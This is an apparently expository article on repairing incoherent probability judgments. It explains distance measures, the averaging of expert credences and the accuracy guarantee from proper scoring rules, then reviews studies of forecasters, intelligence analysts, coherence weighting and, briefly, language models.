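Suppose she has studied the evidence for a pandemic carefully but answered the other question in a hurry. Weights of 4 and 1 would give 0.58, and the reverse would give 0.82. Changing the measure moved her credence between 0.70 and 0.83, but changing the weights can move it anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. The choice of weights therefore deserves at least as much attention as the choice of measure.

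Good weights are easiest to find when the developer has a record of past errors. Under squared distance, if the errors are random and independent, an answer whose typical error is twice as large as another's should get a quarter of the weight. For the transposed binary KL, the natural weight is the number of cases behind each estimate. A developer with neither error records nor case counts could ask people how confident they are in each answer, but would need to check that their confident answers are more accurate. Coherence weighting, which gives more weight to people who contradict themselves less, doesn't need a record of past errors.

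### Repairing and averaging several experts

Benito, a second expert in Pettigrew's paper, has credences of 0.2 for a pandemic and 0.6 for no pandemic. To get one coherent answer from both experts, we could repair each expert's credences and then average them, or average first and then repair the result.

We also have to choose an average. The arithmetic average of two credences is half their sum. The geometric average is the square root of their product, and we then rescale the results to sum to 1. With equal weights for the two experts, the combined credence in a pandemic is:

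| Distance and average | Repair, then average | Average, then repair |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, arithmetic | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Squared, geometric | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Generalized KL, arithmetic | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Generalized KL, geometric | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The order makes no difference in the first and last rows. Pettigrew proves that this holds for any credences in a proposition and its negation. A one-step method, which picks the coherent credences with the smallest average distance to all the experts' credences, also gives the same result. Among additive Bregman divergences measured from coherence, only squared distance (or a multiple of it) produces this agreement with arithmetic averages, and only generalized KL does with geometric ones. When distance is measured to coherence, more divergences produce it with arithmetic averages, including the transposed binary KL, but none do with geometric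 averages.

The squared-distance result doesn't always hold for longer partitions, because the repair sometimes sets a credence to zero. For example, squared distance repairs the credences of the doctor who gave three diagnoses 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05 to 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If a second doctor gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which is already coherent, repairing before averaging gives the third diagnosis 0.25, but averaging before repairing gives it 0.23. Generalized KL and geometric averages still agree on partitions of any size.

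They can give different answers when the questions overlap. Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.2 to the next pandemic coming this year, 0.3 to next year and 0.5 to later. Another gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Geometric averaging gives a 0.743 chance that it comes by the end of next year. If we also ask both experts for that chance directly, and they give the sums of their earlier answers, the one-step method with generalized KL lowers it to 0.727. With squared distance and arithmetic averages, the chance is 0.70 whether or not we ask the extra question.

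### Should the order matter?

Pettigrew gives a "no dilemmas" argument that the procedures should agree. If they give different answers and we have no good reason to prefer one procedure, we can't justify acting on its answer instead of another's. We should therefore choose a distance and an average that make the procedures agree. Someone who already favours arithmetic averages would then have a reason to use squared distance.

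The argument has some practical force. One office might repair each expert's answers before averaging them, while another averages first and then repairs the result. It would be odd if a vaccine order depended on which office handled the forms.

But sometimes there is a good reason to prefer one order. If the experts will check the repairs to their credences, the repairs have to come before the averaging, because Amira can approve or reject a change to her own numbers but not a change to an average. Pettigrew accepts that the cause of the incoherence might also favour one order, though he finds the example he discusses unconvincing.

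The argument also leaves more than one possible answer. Squared distance with arithmetic averages gives 0.50 in either order, and generalized KL with geometric averages gives 0.56. Binary KL gives 0.53 in either order if we average the experts' odds geometrically, one question at a time. A ministry deciding whether to pay 52 million dollars for the vaccine would still have to choose among these answers.

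No single method can avoid every such dilemma. If all the experts learn the same new fact, geometric averaging gives the same result whether we update before or after combining their credences, but arithmetic averaging usually doesn't. Arithmetic averaging does better when questions overlap. The argument gives us good reason to match the average to the distance, but little reason to choose a particular average or distance.

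A developer who can't decide which distance to use might compromise by minimizing the largest of several. Mohri and colleagues show that this can move a model further from the correct answer, as measured by one of those distances. In their example, a model is certain of answer A under one wording and certain of answer B under an equivalent one. They use two versions of squared distance, one with extra weight on A under the first wording and the other with extra weight on B under the second. The compromise gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each under both wordings. If B is correct, the compromise makes the model less accurate under the second wording, where it was already right. When the extra weight is 13 times the normal weight, the second measure puts the compromise twice as far from the correct answer as the original model was.

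## Are the repaired beliefs guaranteed to be more accurate?

Projection makes incoherent judgments more accurate in total, whatever turns out to be true, as long as the distance it minimizes matches the way we score accuracy. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the pandemic comes, Amira's credences of 0.5 that it will and 0.1 that it won't have a penalty of 0.5² + 0.1², or 0.26. If it doesn't come, the penalty is 0.5² + 0.9², or 1.06. Projection by squared distance changes her credences to 0.7 and 0.3, which lowers the penalty by 0.08 in both cases, to 0.18 and 0.98.

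### The theorem

De Finetti proved a result of this kind for the Brier score. In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce used similar reasoning to argue that incoherent credences are defective even for someone who never bets. He restates and revises the argument in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009). Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved the general theorem, which covers every continuous proper scoring rule, in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007).

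A proper scoring rule is a penalty for inaccurate credences whose expected value is lowest when people report their true credence. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain expects a Brier penalty (the squared error) of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and 0.2425 if they report 0.65, so they have no reason to exaggerate. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, because the same person would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6, 0.47 for reporting 0.65, and only 0.40 for reporting 1.

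The theorem shows that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible world. It also shows that every alternative to a coherent set has a higher total penalty in at least one possible world.

Predd and colleagues find the better set by projection, which means choosing the coherent credences closest to the stated ones. The distance from a repaired credence *r* to a stated credence *s* is the extra penalty expected from reporting *s* if the true probability were *r*. For the Brier score, this is squared distance. For the logarithmic score, which penalizes each judgment by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, it is binary KL divergence. As Hess and Levine state the result, the penalty falls in every possible world by at least the distance from the repaired credences to the stated ones.

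Amira's repair moves each credence by 0.2, so the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which is exactly how much she gains. Under the logarithmic score, the matching repair sets her credence in a pandemic to 0.75 and lowers her penalty by about 0.22 whether or not the pandemic happens.

The guaranteed gain is small when the judgments are nearly coherent. If Amira had said 0.68 and 0.28, repairing them would improve her Brier score by only 0.0008. The theorem also doesn't compare her repaired credences with better-informed ones. Someone who knew only that pandemics are rare might have given 0.04 to a pandemic and 0.96 to no pandemic. If no pandemic comes, that person's penalty would be about 0.003, while the penalty for Amira's repaired credences would be 0.98.

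### Why projection always helps

For squared distance, the proof uses little more than Pythagoras' theorem. Amira's credences are a point on a graph, with her credence in a pandemic on the horizontal axis and her credence in no pandemic on the vertical axis. The two possible worlds are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences lie on the straight line between them. Her Brier penalty is the squared distance from her point to the actual world.

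Amira's stated credences are (0.5, 0.1). Her repaired credences are the nearest point on the line, (0.7, 0.3), and the path between the two points meets the line at a right angle. Her stated credences, her repaired credences and either world therefore form a right-angled triangle, whose longest side runs from her stated credences to that world. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of that side is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26 for one world and 0.08 + 0.98 = 1.06 for the other. The repair reduces her squared distance from either world by 0.08.

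With more propositions, the nearest coherent point may lie on an edge or at a corner, and the angle there may be larger than a right angle, which only increases the gain. The angle can't be smaller than a right angle. If it were, a short step from the repaired point towards that world would bring us closer to the stated judgments. The step would also stay within the coherent set, because the set contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the repaired point would not have been the nearest.

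For example, projection changed the doctor's probabilities for three diagnoses from 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05 to 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If the first or second diagnosis is right, the Brier penalty falls by 0.0225, the squared distance between the old and new probabilities. If the third is right, the penalty falls by more, from 1.80 to 1.68. Lowering the third probability to 0 raises the penalty in that case, but lowering the probabilities of the two wrong diagnoses reduces it by more.

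For other proper scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace Pythagoras' theorem with a corresponding inequality for Bregman divergences. They need a separate argument when the score can be infinite. For example, someone who is certain both that it will rain and that it won't gets an infinite logarithmic penalty whatever happens. Projection can't repair these credences, but changing both to 0.5 would make the penalty finite.

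The same geometry has two practical consequences:

- The faster method that repairs one group of judgments at a time never increases the Brier penalty at any step, because each group's coherent set includes every possible world. A developer who stops the program early keeps the gains made so far.
- The repaired judgments are also closer to the true probabilities, if there are any. If the real chance of a pandemic were 0.2, Amira's squared distance from the correct pair, 0.2 and 0.8, would fall from 0.58 to 0.50. This matters for experiments in which researchers know the right probability and compare people's answers with it.

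The proof doesn't extend to conditional probabilities, because their coherent set can have dents.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the total penalty but not each judgment. If no pandemic comes, raising Amira's credence in a pandemic from 0.5 to 0.7 made it less accurate. Her credence in no pandemic improved by more when it rose from 0.1 to 0.3, so the total penalty still fell. If the pandemic does come, her credence in no pandemic became less accurate instead.

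This matters to anyone who uses only one of the numbers. Suppose the vaccine costs 60 million dollars and would save 100 million in a pandemic. A program that uses only Amira's credence in a pandemic would not buy the vaccine at 0.5 but would at 0.7. If no pandemic came, the repair would have cost the ministry 60 million dollars, even though it made her two credences more accurate in total.

Using a distance that doesn't match the score can also lose the guarantee, as Amira's Brier penalties show:

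| Amira's credence in a pandemic, and in none | Pandemic comes | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Stated: 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| Squared distance: 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Binary KL: 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| Generalized KL: 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.06 | 1.39 |

The two KL repairs do better than squared distance if the pandemic comes, but worse than the stated credences if it doesn't. Each would improve on the stated credences in both cases if accuracy were measured by its own matching score. Transposed binary KL matches no proper scoring rule, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it improves accuracy, although for Amira it happens to produce the same 0.70 as squared distance.

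A mismatch can be much worse than this. If the third diagnosis is right, the doctor's stated judgments have a penalty of about 5.7 on the logarithmic score. The squared-distance repair has an infinite penalty, because it sets the probability of that diagnosis to zero.

The guarantee also requires the score to weight each question as the repair does. If an interviewer asks Amira about "no pandemic" three times, the squared-distance repair gives a pandemic a probability of 0.80. This repair is guaranteed to improve a score that also counts that question three times. But if the score counts each question once and no pandemic comes, her penalty rises from 1.06 to 1.28.

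The repair doesn't change Amira's mean absolute error, the average size of her errors. It is 0.3 before and after the repair if the pandemic comes, and 0.7 if it doesn't, because raising both credences by 0.2 moves one 0.2 closer to the truth and the other 0.2 further away.

Absolute error can even favour incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives the example of three possibilities, exactly one of which is true. A credence of 1/3 in each gives a total absolute error of 4/3, while a credence of 0 in each gives a total of only 1, even though the second set is incoherent because one of the possibilities must be true. A study that measures mean absolute error is therefore testing for an improvement that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

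### Many coherent sets are better than the stated one

The theorem shows that Amira should prefer some coherent set of credences to her own, but not that she should choose the nearest one. On the Brier score, any coherent credence in a pandemic from 0.64 to 0.72 beats her stated credences whether or not a pandemic occurs. If the vaccine cost 68 million dollars, the ministry would buy it at 0.72 but not at 0.64.

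A credence of 0.70 guarantees Amira the largest gain, 0.08. At 0.66, she would gain 0.19 if no pandemic came but only 0.03 if one did, so her guaranteed gain would be 0.03. If any other credences guaranteed her more than 0.08, someone whose real credences were 0.7 and 0.3 would expect a lower penalty from reporting the other credences than from reporting their own, which a proper scoring rule rules out.

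A large guaranteed gain matters most to someone who has no idea which world is real. Anyone who knows that flu pandemics are rare has a reason to prefer 0.66, or to go below the range and give up the guarantee. So a cautious repairer who wants accuracy has a reason to choose the nearest set, but a repairer with relevant knowledge may do better by using that knowledge.

The range also depends on the score. On the logarithmic score, it runs from about 0.68 to 0.77. A developer who couldn't choose between the two scores could pick a credence between 0.68 and 0.72 and be certain of improving both.

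### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Philosophers have mostly used these results to argue that rational people have coherent credences. Hájek, in *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?* (2008), objects that early arguments of this form are invalid. They start from a theorem that incoherent credences have a certain defect and conclude that rationality requires coherence. But if coherent credences could have the same defect, avoiding it would be no reason to become coherent.

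Joyce accepts that his 1998 paper didn't adequately defend the claim that nothing beats coherent credences in every world. The second half of the theorem proves this claim for proper scoring rules. Suppose some alternative did at least as well as Amira's repaired 0.7 and 0.3 in both worlds. Someone with those credences would then expect the alternative to do at least as well as their own, so the rule would not be proper.

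Philosophers also disagree about why we should use a proper scoring rule. Joyce argues that a good measure should never count coherent credences as beaten, because any of them could be the right response to some evidence. If Amira learned only that the objective chance of a pandemic was 0.7, she ought to have a credence of 0.7 that there will be a pandemic and 0.3 that there won't. Hájek replies that some coherent credences could not be objective chances. A person can be 70% confident in a mathematical claim, for example, but it's hard to see how the claim could have a 70% chance of being true. Pettigrew has defended Joyce against this objection.

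A later criticism is that requiring a proper scoring rule biases the argument in favor of coherence. Under a proper rule, people with coherent credences never expect to do better by reporting different ones, but people with incoherent credences may. The philosopher Alexander Pruss develops this criticism, which he credits to Norton, and concludes that accuracy arguments provide some evidence for coherence, "but not very much". *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the argument doesn't need one of Predd and colleagues' assumptions, that the total penalty is the sum of separate penalties for each judgment. The paper still requires the rule to be proper, so it doesn't answer Pruss's criticism.

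These objections matter less to a developer than to a philosopher. A developer who pays forecasters by the Brier score because it rewards honest reports can use the guarantee without showing that incoherence is irrational. But if the developer cares about some other measure of accuracy, the theorem gives no reason to repair the beliefs.

### Is it always better to be less incoherent?

People often can't make all their judgments coherent, but a partial repair can still help. De Bona and Staffel (2017) proved that it does if the judgments move in a straight line towards the nearest coherent set and the score meets a convexity condition, as the Brier score does. If Amira goes only halfway, to 0.6 and 0.2, her penalties fall to 0.20 and 1.00, which is three quarters of the guaranteed gain from a full repair. The most she can lose for certain on a pair of $1 tickets also falls, from 40 cents to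 20.

The guarantee only compares Amira with a repaired version of herself. A more coherent person can still be less accurate than she is. Someone with credences of 0.95 in a pandemic and 0.05 in no pandemic is coherent, but if no pandemic comes, their Brier penalty is about 1.8, compared with Amira's 1.06. So the guarantee is no reason to trust her less than someone else whose credences add up to 1.

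Babic argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) that comparisons between people are also unstable, because they can depend on what evidence turns up. In his example, A and B are unsure how a coin is biased. Each spreads their credence over every possible chance θ of tails, from 0 to 1, so their total credence is the area under a curve, which should be 1. A's curve is 1/(1 − θ), which has an infinite area. B's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has an area of π, about 3.14, so B is closer to coherence.

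They toss the coin once, and each multiplies their curve by the probability of the result. If it lands tails, A's area is still infinite and B's falls to about 1.57, so B remains closer to coherence. If it lands heads, B's area also falls to about 1.57, but A's curve becomes flat with an area of exactly 1, which makes A perfectly coherent. Both followed the same procedure, so only luck decided which ended up closer to coherence.

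One could reply that A and B should have divided by the new total, as Bayes' theorem normally requires. Babic answers that this would erase all of B's incoherence at once, so its degree would no longer matter. A also couldn't have divided before the toss, because the area under A's curve is infinite and no division makes it equal to 1. Statisticians sometimes start from curves like A's, so Babic doesn't think we can simply forbid them.

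De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, respond with a different way to learn from evidence, which always ends in coherent credences. They recommend that people plan updates that fit a coherent set of credences as close as possible to their current ones, so that the plans don't increase the amount they can be made to lose for certain. In one of their examples, adapted here to flu, a forecaster gives 0.4 to a severe pandemic, 0.4 to a mild one, 0.9 to a pandemic of either kind, and 0.1 to none. With stakes of at most $1 per bet, she can already be made to lose 10 cents for certain. If she plans to have a credence of 0.5 in a severe pandemic once she learns that a pandemic has begun, her sure loss stays at 10 cents. If she plans on 0.3, it rises to 23 cents.

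Babic's example is a good reason not to rank people by how incoherent they are after they see evidence. It is a weaker objection to repairing a finite list of judgments, since their total can't be infinite and a system can repair them before it updates. But new evidence can still undo the gain from a repair. Suppose the doctor's patient takes a test whose result is 100 times as likely under the third diagnosis as under either of the others. Without a repair, updating the stated 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05 by Bayes' theorem and dividing by the total raises the third diagnosis to 0.81. After the squared-distance repair, it stays at zero. If the third diagnosis is correct, the Brier penalty is 1.68 with the repair and 0.06 without it. The binary KL repair leaves the third diagnosis at about 0.02, and the test then raises it to 0.71.

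## How much accuracy has repair gained in studies of people?

Repairing each person's judgments separately lowered Brier scores by 9% to 19% in five sets of forecasts and lowered the mean absolute error of a group of intelligence analysts by 35%. The theorem guarantees that projection by squared distance improves the Brier score, so these studies are mainly useful for showing how large the gain is and where it comes from.

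Published figures often combine gains from up to three sources: repairing each person's judgments, averaging over several people, and coherence weighting, which gives more weight in the average to people whose judgments needed less repair. An AI system that learns from a single person can use only the repair.

### Forecasts of stocks, basketball and house prices

Osherson and colleagues found in an early test that students' repaired weather estimates were reliably more accurate than their stated ones on a quadratic score, which, like the Brier score, penalizes squared errors.

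Predd and colleagues give enough detail to separate the effect of repair from that of averaging. They used five existing sets of forecasts, in which students forecast stock prices and the economy, basketball fans forecast events in two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners made forecasts about local property and pollution. Each person judged 34 events. Ten were simple, and the other 24 joined two simple events with "and" or "or", sometimes with a "not". The table gives the average Brier score per judgment, where lower is better.

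| Forecasts | People | Stated | Each person repaired | Averaged, no repair | Whole panel repaired together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economy | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston property and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

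Neither repair nor averaging could have made these scores worse, however the events turned out, so only the size of the improvement is informative. Someone who knew nothing and answered 0.5 to every question would score 0.25. The stock forecasters and the homeowners scored worse than that on average, even after repair improved their individual judgments.

Averaging alone improved accuracy more than repair alone in every set except the stocks, although the difference was tiny for the first basketball game. The stock questions used 30 simple events instead of 10, so fewer students probably judged each event, and averaging the judgments of one or two people removes little error.

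The gains from repair and averaging also overlap. For the economic forecasts, repair alone lowered the score by 0.023, averaging alone by 0.036, and the two together by only 0.043. Averaging cancels some of the random errors that make people incoherent, which leaves less to repair. After averaging, repair lowered the score by a further 14% for stocks but only 3% to 7% for the other sets. A developer who already has a panel should therefore expect less from repair than one with a single person's judgments.

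Predd and colleagues also measured the slope, which is the average probability people gave to events that happened minus the average they gave to events that didn't. A higher slope is better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that repair will raise it. Repairing each person's judgments raised the slope in all five sets, from 0.064 to 0.109 for stocks and from 0.129 to 0.210 for the homeowners. In four of the five sets, repairing the whole panel together gave a slightly lower slope than repairing each person separately.

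Logic alone could explain part of the rise. If someone thinks "both happen" is more likely than either event alone, repair lowers their estimate for "both happen". If they think "at least one happens" is less likely than either event alone, repair raises that estimate. Since "at least one" comes true more often than "both", these changes would tend to raise the slope even for a person who had picked every number at random.

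### The intelligence analysts

Mandel and colleagues set a problem whose correct answer they could calculate, which makes the repair's effect easier to see. The 50 British analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average, read about a region where four tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also learned how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe. A detained man had six of the traits and lacked the other six. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives the probabilities that he belongs to each tribe as 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31.

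Half the analysts, chosen at random, used a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. They rated how consistent each piece of evidence was with each hypothesis, then added up only the inconsistencies. The other half worked however they liked. Both groups gave the tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 1, and the average excess was larger in the group that used the technique.

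The mean absolute error of the four tribe probabilities was 0.26 with the technique and 0.21 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all 50 analysts, the error was 0.23, and projecting each analyst's four probabilities lowered it to 0.15. The group that had used the technique gained more, because more of its error came from totals that were too high. After the repair, the two groups were about equally accurate.

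Repairing the judgments of all 50 analysts and then averaging them cut the error by 61%, to 0.09. Repair accounts for 0.08 of that reduction and averaging for 0.06. Most of the gain from averaging came from very small groups, and adding a fourth analyst to a group of three made no clear difference.

Dividing each analyst's numbers by their total would have worked slightly better than projection, with an error of 0.13 instead of 0.15. This may be because projection reduces some small probabilities to zero, and no tribe's correct probability was below 0.08. But the study had only one set of correct answers, so it can't show which method is better in general.

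The theorem does not guarantee a lower mean absolute error, so something else must explain the improvement. The correct probabilities sum to 1. If an analyst's four probabilities sum to 1.6, they are too high by 0.15 on average, and lowering all of them will usually bring most of them closer to the correct values. The repair can do this without any information about which tribe the man belongs to.

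### Random numbers improve as much

Mandel and colleagues checked this by generating 10,000 sets of four random numbers between 0 and 1 and repairing them in the same way.

| Mean absolute error | Analysts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| After repair | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| After repair and averaging | 0.09 | about 0.135 |

Repair cut the error of the random numbers by 36% and that of the analysts by 35%. Averaging helped the random numbers too. The average of many repaired random sets approaches 0.25 for each tribe, and that answer would have an error of 0.135.

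So the gain from repair shows that the analysts' totals were too high, not that they knew the answer. Someone who gave every tribe 25% would have been more accurate than the typical analyst was after repair. Someone who ignored all 12 traits and copied the tribes' shares of the population would have had an error of 0.095, about the same as the repaired average of all 50 analysts.

The analysts did have some knowledge, since their error was 0.10 lower than that of the random numbers before the repair and 0.06 lower afterwards. In a stricter test, the researchers divided each analyst's numbers by their total and compared them with the same numbers assigned to the tribes in every possible order. The error was 0.13 with the analyst's own assignment and 0.16 on average over all the orders. Knowing which tribe should get which number therefore lowered the error by only about 0.03.

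Averaging the analysts' judgments recovered more of this knowledge. Individual analysts were poor at ranking the tribes from least to most likely, and their rankings had an average correlation of less than 0.3 with the correct one. Averaging the judgments of a larger group produced a more accurate ranking, while averaging random numbers did not improve it.

A program that has to act on an analyst's judgments is still better off with an error of 0.15 than 0.23, wherever the improvement came from. But a developer who wants to claim that a system has extracted people's knowledge should put random numbers through the same procedure and report how much better the people's judgments did. Predd and colleagues report Brier scores without this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depended on what the forecasters knew.

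### Giving more weight to coherent people

Coherence weighting treats incoherence as a sign that a judge may be less reliable. Wang, Kulkarni and Poor (2009) proposed giving more coherent judges larger weights when combining a panel's forecasts, in *Aggregating disparate judgments using a coherence penalty*. Two logically related questions per person are enough to calculate the weights.

The usual measure of a person's incoherence is *d*, the straight-line distance between their stated and repaired judgments. Collins and colleagues compare three formulas that turn this distance into a weight for that person. An exponential formula comes from *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*. A linear formula comes from Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, and a rank-based formula comes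 from Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*. In each, the developer chooses a number β that sets how much incoherence lowers a person's weight. When β is 0, everyone gets the same weight.

The table shows the weights for three people whose judgments moved by 0, 0.1 and 0.3 during repair. *D* is the largest distance in the group.

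| Formula | Weight | Weights when β = 1 | Weights when β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−βd) | 1, 0.90, 0.74 | 1, 0.37, 0.05 |
| Linear | ((D − d)/D)^β | 1, 0.67, 0 | 1, 0.02, 0 |
| Rank | (1/rank)^β | 1, 0.50, 0.33 | 1, 0.001, 0.00002 |

The linear formula always gives the least coherent person no weight, so in a group of two it uses only the more coherent person's judgments. The rank formula gives the second most coherent person the same weight whether they were nearly coherent or very incoherent. Collins and colleagues prefer the exponential formula, partly because it allows a milder penalty for incoherence.

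*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports the largest test, which used forecasts of the 2008 US election. Repairing the forecasts with weights based on two measures of each judge's credibility made them significantly more accurate than repair without weights.

Karvetski and colleagues report an improvement of up to 30% over a simple average, using data from two studies. That figure combines the effects of repair and weighting. One of the data sets came from 58 psychology students, who judged four related statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. For the first moon landing, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was.

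Fan and colleagues asked people for probabilities directly and derived others from people's judgments of how much more likely one event was than another. Some questions required forecasts, and others concerned events with known distributions. Repair improved accuracy in every case, but the benefit of weighting varied with how they asked the questions and calculated the weights.

To isolate the effect of weighting, Collins and colleagues first repaired everyone's judgments, then compared weighted averages with equally weighted ones. They analysed the 58 students' answers to general-knowledge questions and the turtle problem, in which people worked out some probabilities from others. For each data set, they drew 1,000 random groups of up to 100 people, and the same person could appear more than once in a group. In the best case, weighting reduced the mean absolute error by 21.4% for the general-knowledge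 questions and 38.0% for the turtle problem.

Those are the best results from hundreds of combinations of formula, β and group size. The general knowledge result came from the rank formula with a β of 100, and the turtle result came from the linear formula with a β of 10. A developer who has to choose a formula before seeing the answers should expect a smaller gain.

For the intelligence analysts, the weighted average was slightly less accurate than the unweighted average. Mandel and colleagues used the exponential formula with a β of 5. An analyst who gave each of the four tribes a probability of 0.5 would have a total of 2 and a *d* of 0.5, and so would get about 8% of the weight of a fully coherent analyst. Changing β made little difference to the accuracy.

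The analysts' problem and the turtle problem both gave people the statistics they needed, but an analyst could be coherent just by making four numbers add up to 1, without understanding the evidence. In the turtle problem, the coherence rule was Bayes' theorem, so people who applied it correctly to the numbers they were given were both coherent and right. Mandel and colleagues suggest another reason. Coherence may help identify who knows the facts on general-knowledge questions, but the analysts had all received the same information, so repair may already have produced most of the available gain.

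### Asking related questions far apart

Collins and colleagues found that weighting worked better when people judged related statements far apart. Of the 58 students, 30 judged one statement on every topic before returning to the first topic. The other 28 judged all the statements on a topic in a row.

Someone who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will give him a probability of 1 and Aldrin a probability of 0, however far apart the questions are. Someone who is guessing may say 0.6 for Armstrong, forget that answer, and say 0.7 for Aldrin an hour later. If the questions come together, the guesser can see that the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1 and adjust them. The answers then look as coherent as an expert's, though the guesser still doesn't know who was first.

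In random groups of two people, the weighted average beat the unweighted one more than 82% of the time when the questions were spaced apart, and more than 59% of the time when they were asked together. It won in every group of at least 11 people with spaced questions, and of at least 27 with questions asked together. But all the groups were drawn from the same few dozen students, so this doesn't mean that weighting would always win with new people. The two ways of spacing the questions were also tested in separate experiments, so other differences between the students could have affected the comparison.

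This advice applies only when a system will use coherence to find out who knows the answer. If accuracy depends on reasoning correctly from given information, as in the turtle problem, Collins and colleagues recommend making the logical connections as clear as possible. Someone consulting a single expert also has little reason to space the questions, because there is nobody else to give more weight to. If Amira gave her credences of 0.5 and 0.1 side by side, she could notice that they are incoherent and correct them herself.

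### Does coherence on one topic predict accuracy on another?

Collins and colleagues ran an approximate test of whether one coherence score per person could be used to weight all their later judgments. They weighted each student's answer on a topic by the student's average coherence on the other 59. This produced almost no improvement when related questions were asked together. When the questions were far apart, it helped a little, but much less than using the student's coherence on the topic itself.

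Coherence carried over better in the turtle problem, where people whose unconditional probabilities were coherent tended to give more accurate conditional probabilities, and vice versa. This makes sense because both depend on understanding Bayes' theorem. Even there, weighting people's judgments by their coherence on the other kind of judgment improved accuracy less than weighting by their coherence on the same kind. Fan and colleagues similarly found that weighting helped more on the questions they had used to calculate the weights than on unrelated test questions.

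Several earlier studies, from the 1980s and 1990s, found no consistent relationship between people's coherence and their accuracy. Collins and colleagues argue that those studies had too few participants and measured coherence and accuracy differently. The studies added up errors in both directions when measuring accuracy, but let opposite errors cancel out when measuring coherence. More recently, superforecasters, the top 2% of participants in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, did better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence. Coherence is therefore a plausible sign of general skill, but the students' results suggest that it is a poor guide to whether a person knows a particular fact.

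A developer should therefore calculate the weights separately for each topic. Someone who gives coherent answers about influenza may know a lot about influenza, but that is a poor reason to trust their views on share prices.

### Coherent but wrong

Coherence weighting also gives more weight to people who are coherent by accident. Many people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea, a habit that Karvetski and colleagues call the "fifty–fifty blip". Someone who knows nothing about the question and gives 0.5 to both "Armstrong was first" and "Armstrong was not first" is coherent.

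In the turtle problem, four people answered 0.5 to every question and passed the coherence checks. Their errors averaged about 0.25. When β was 100, the weighted average gave almost all its weight to the most coherent people, so including one of these four could make it much less accurate. Larger groups were more likely to include one, which is why groups of 100 were less accurate than groups of 25 in one version of the problem.

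Researchers can detect people who always say 0.5 by choosing different questions. If someone gives 0.5 to Armstrong, 0.5 to Aldrin and 0.5 to "one or the other of them", the judgments are incoherent, because the third number should be the sum of the other two. Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they calculated the weights from this rule and left out the rule about a statement and its negation.

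No such rule can detect the error of a person who is certain that Aldrin was first. That person gives a probability of 0 to Armstrong, 1 to Aldrin and 1 to "one or other of them", which is as coherent as the correct answer. Suppose the only other person in the group admits not knowing and says 0.5 to all three. Repair changes those answers to 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67. An equal average of the two people then gives Armstrong a probability of 0.17. With the exponential formula and a β of 10, the person who said 0.5 gets only about 6% of the weight of the person who is sure, and Armstrong's probability falls to 0.02, which is even further from the truth.

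Among the students, coherent and certain answers were usually right, so weighting them more heavily reduced the average error. But weighting then helped in a smaller share of groups, because the occasional confident mistake added more error. For the turtle problem, raising β too far increased even the average error. A developer who cannot tell how common confident mistakes are has good reason to keep β moderate.

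The most extreme form of weighting drops everyone who shows any incoherence. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) averaged the answers of only those participants who were coherent on all three of its questions, and obtained a Brier score of 0.194. That is better than the 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time, but it reflects both selecting people and averaging their answers, so it doesn't show that the coherent participants knew more than the others.

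The same study rebuilt people's forecasts from their answers to component questions, using four rules. One rule produced forecasts that were consistent but less accurate than those people had given directly. The guarantee for projection did not apply to this rule because it did not select the nearest coherent set.

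## Does repair also work on the judgments of language models?

Repair also works on the judgments of language models, with the same guarantee as for people, but contradictions are often only a small part of a model's error. In one test against exact answers, disagreement between a system's answers to equivalent questions accounted for 11% to 52% of its average error, depending on the system.

Whether repair works on language models matters because the AI that extracts coherent beliefs from people would probably be one, with incoherent probabilities of its own. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reports human-like errors in all four models tested, though the larger models were more coherent on average. Models are also easier to study than people, because a researcher can ask a model hundreds of related questions, each in a new session with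 no memory of the others.

### How the question changes the answer

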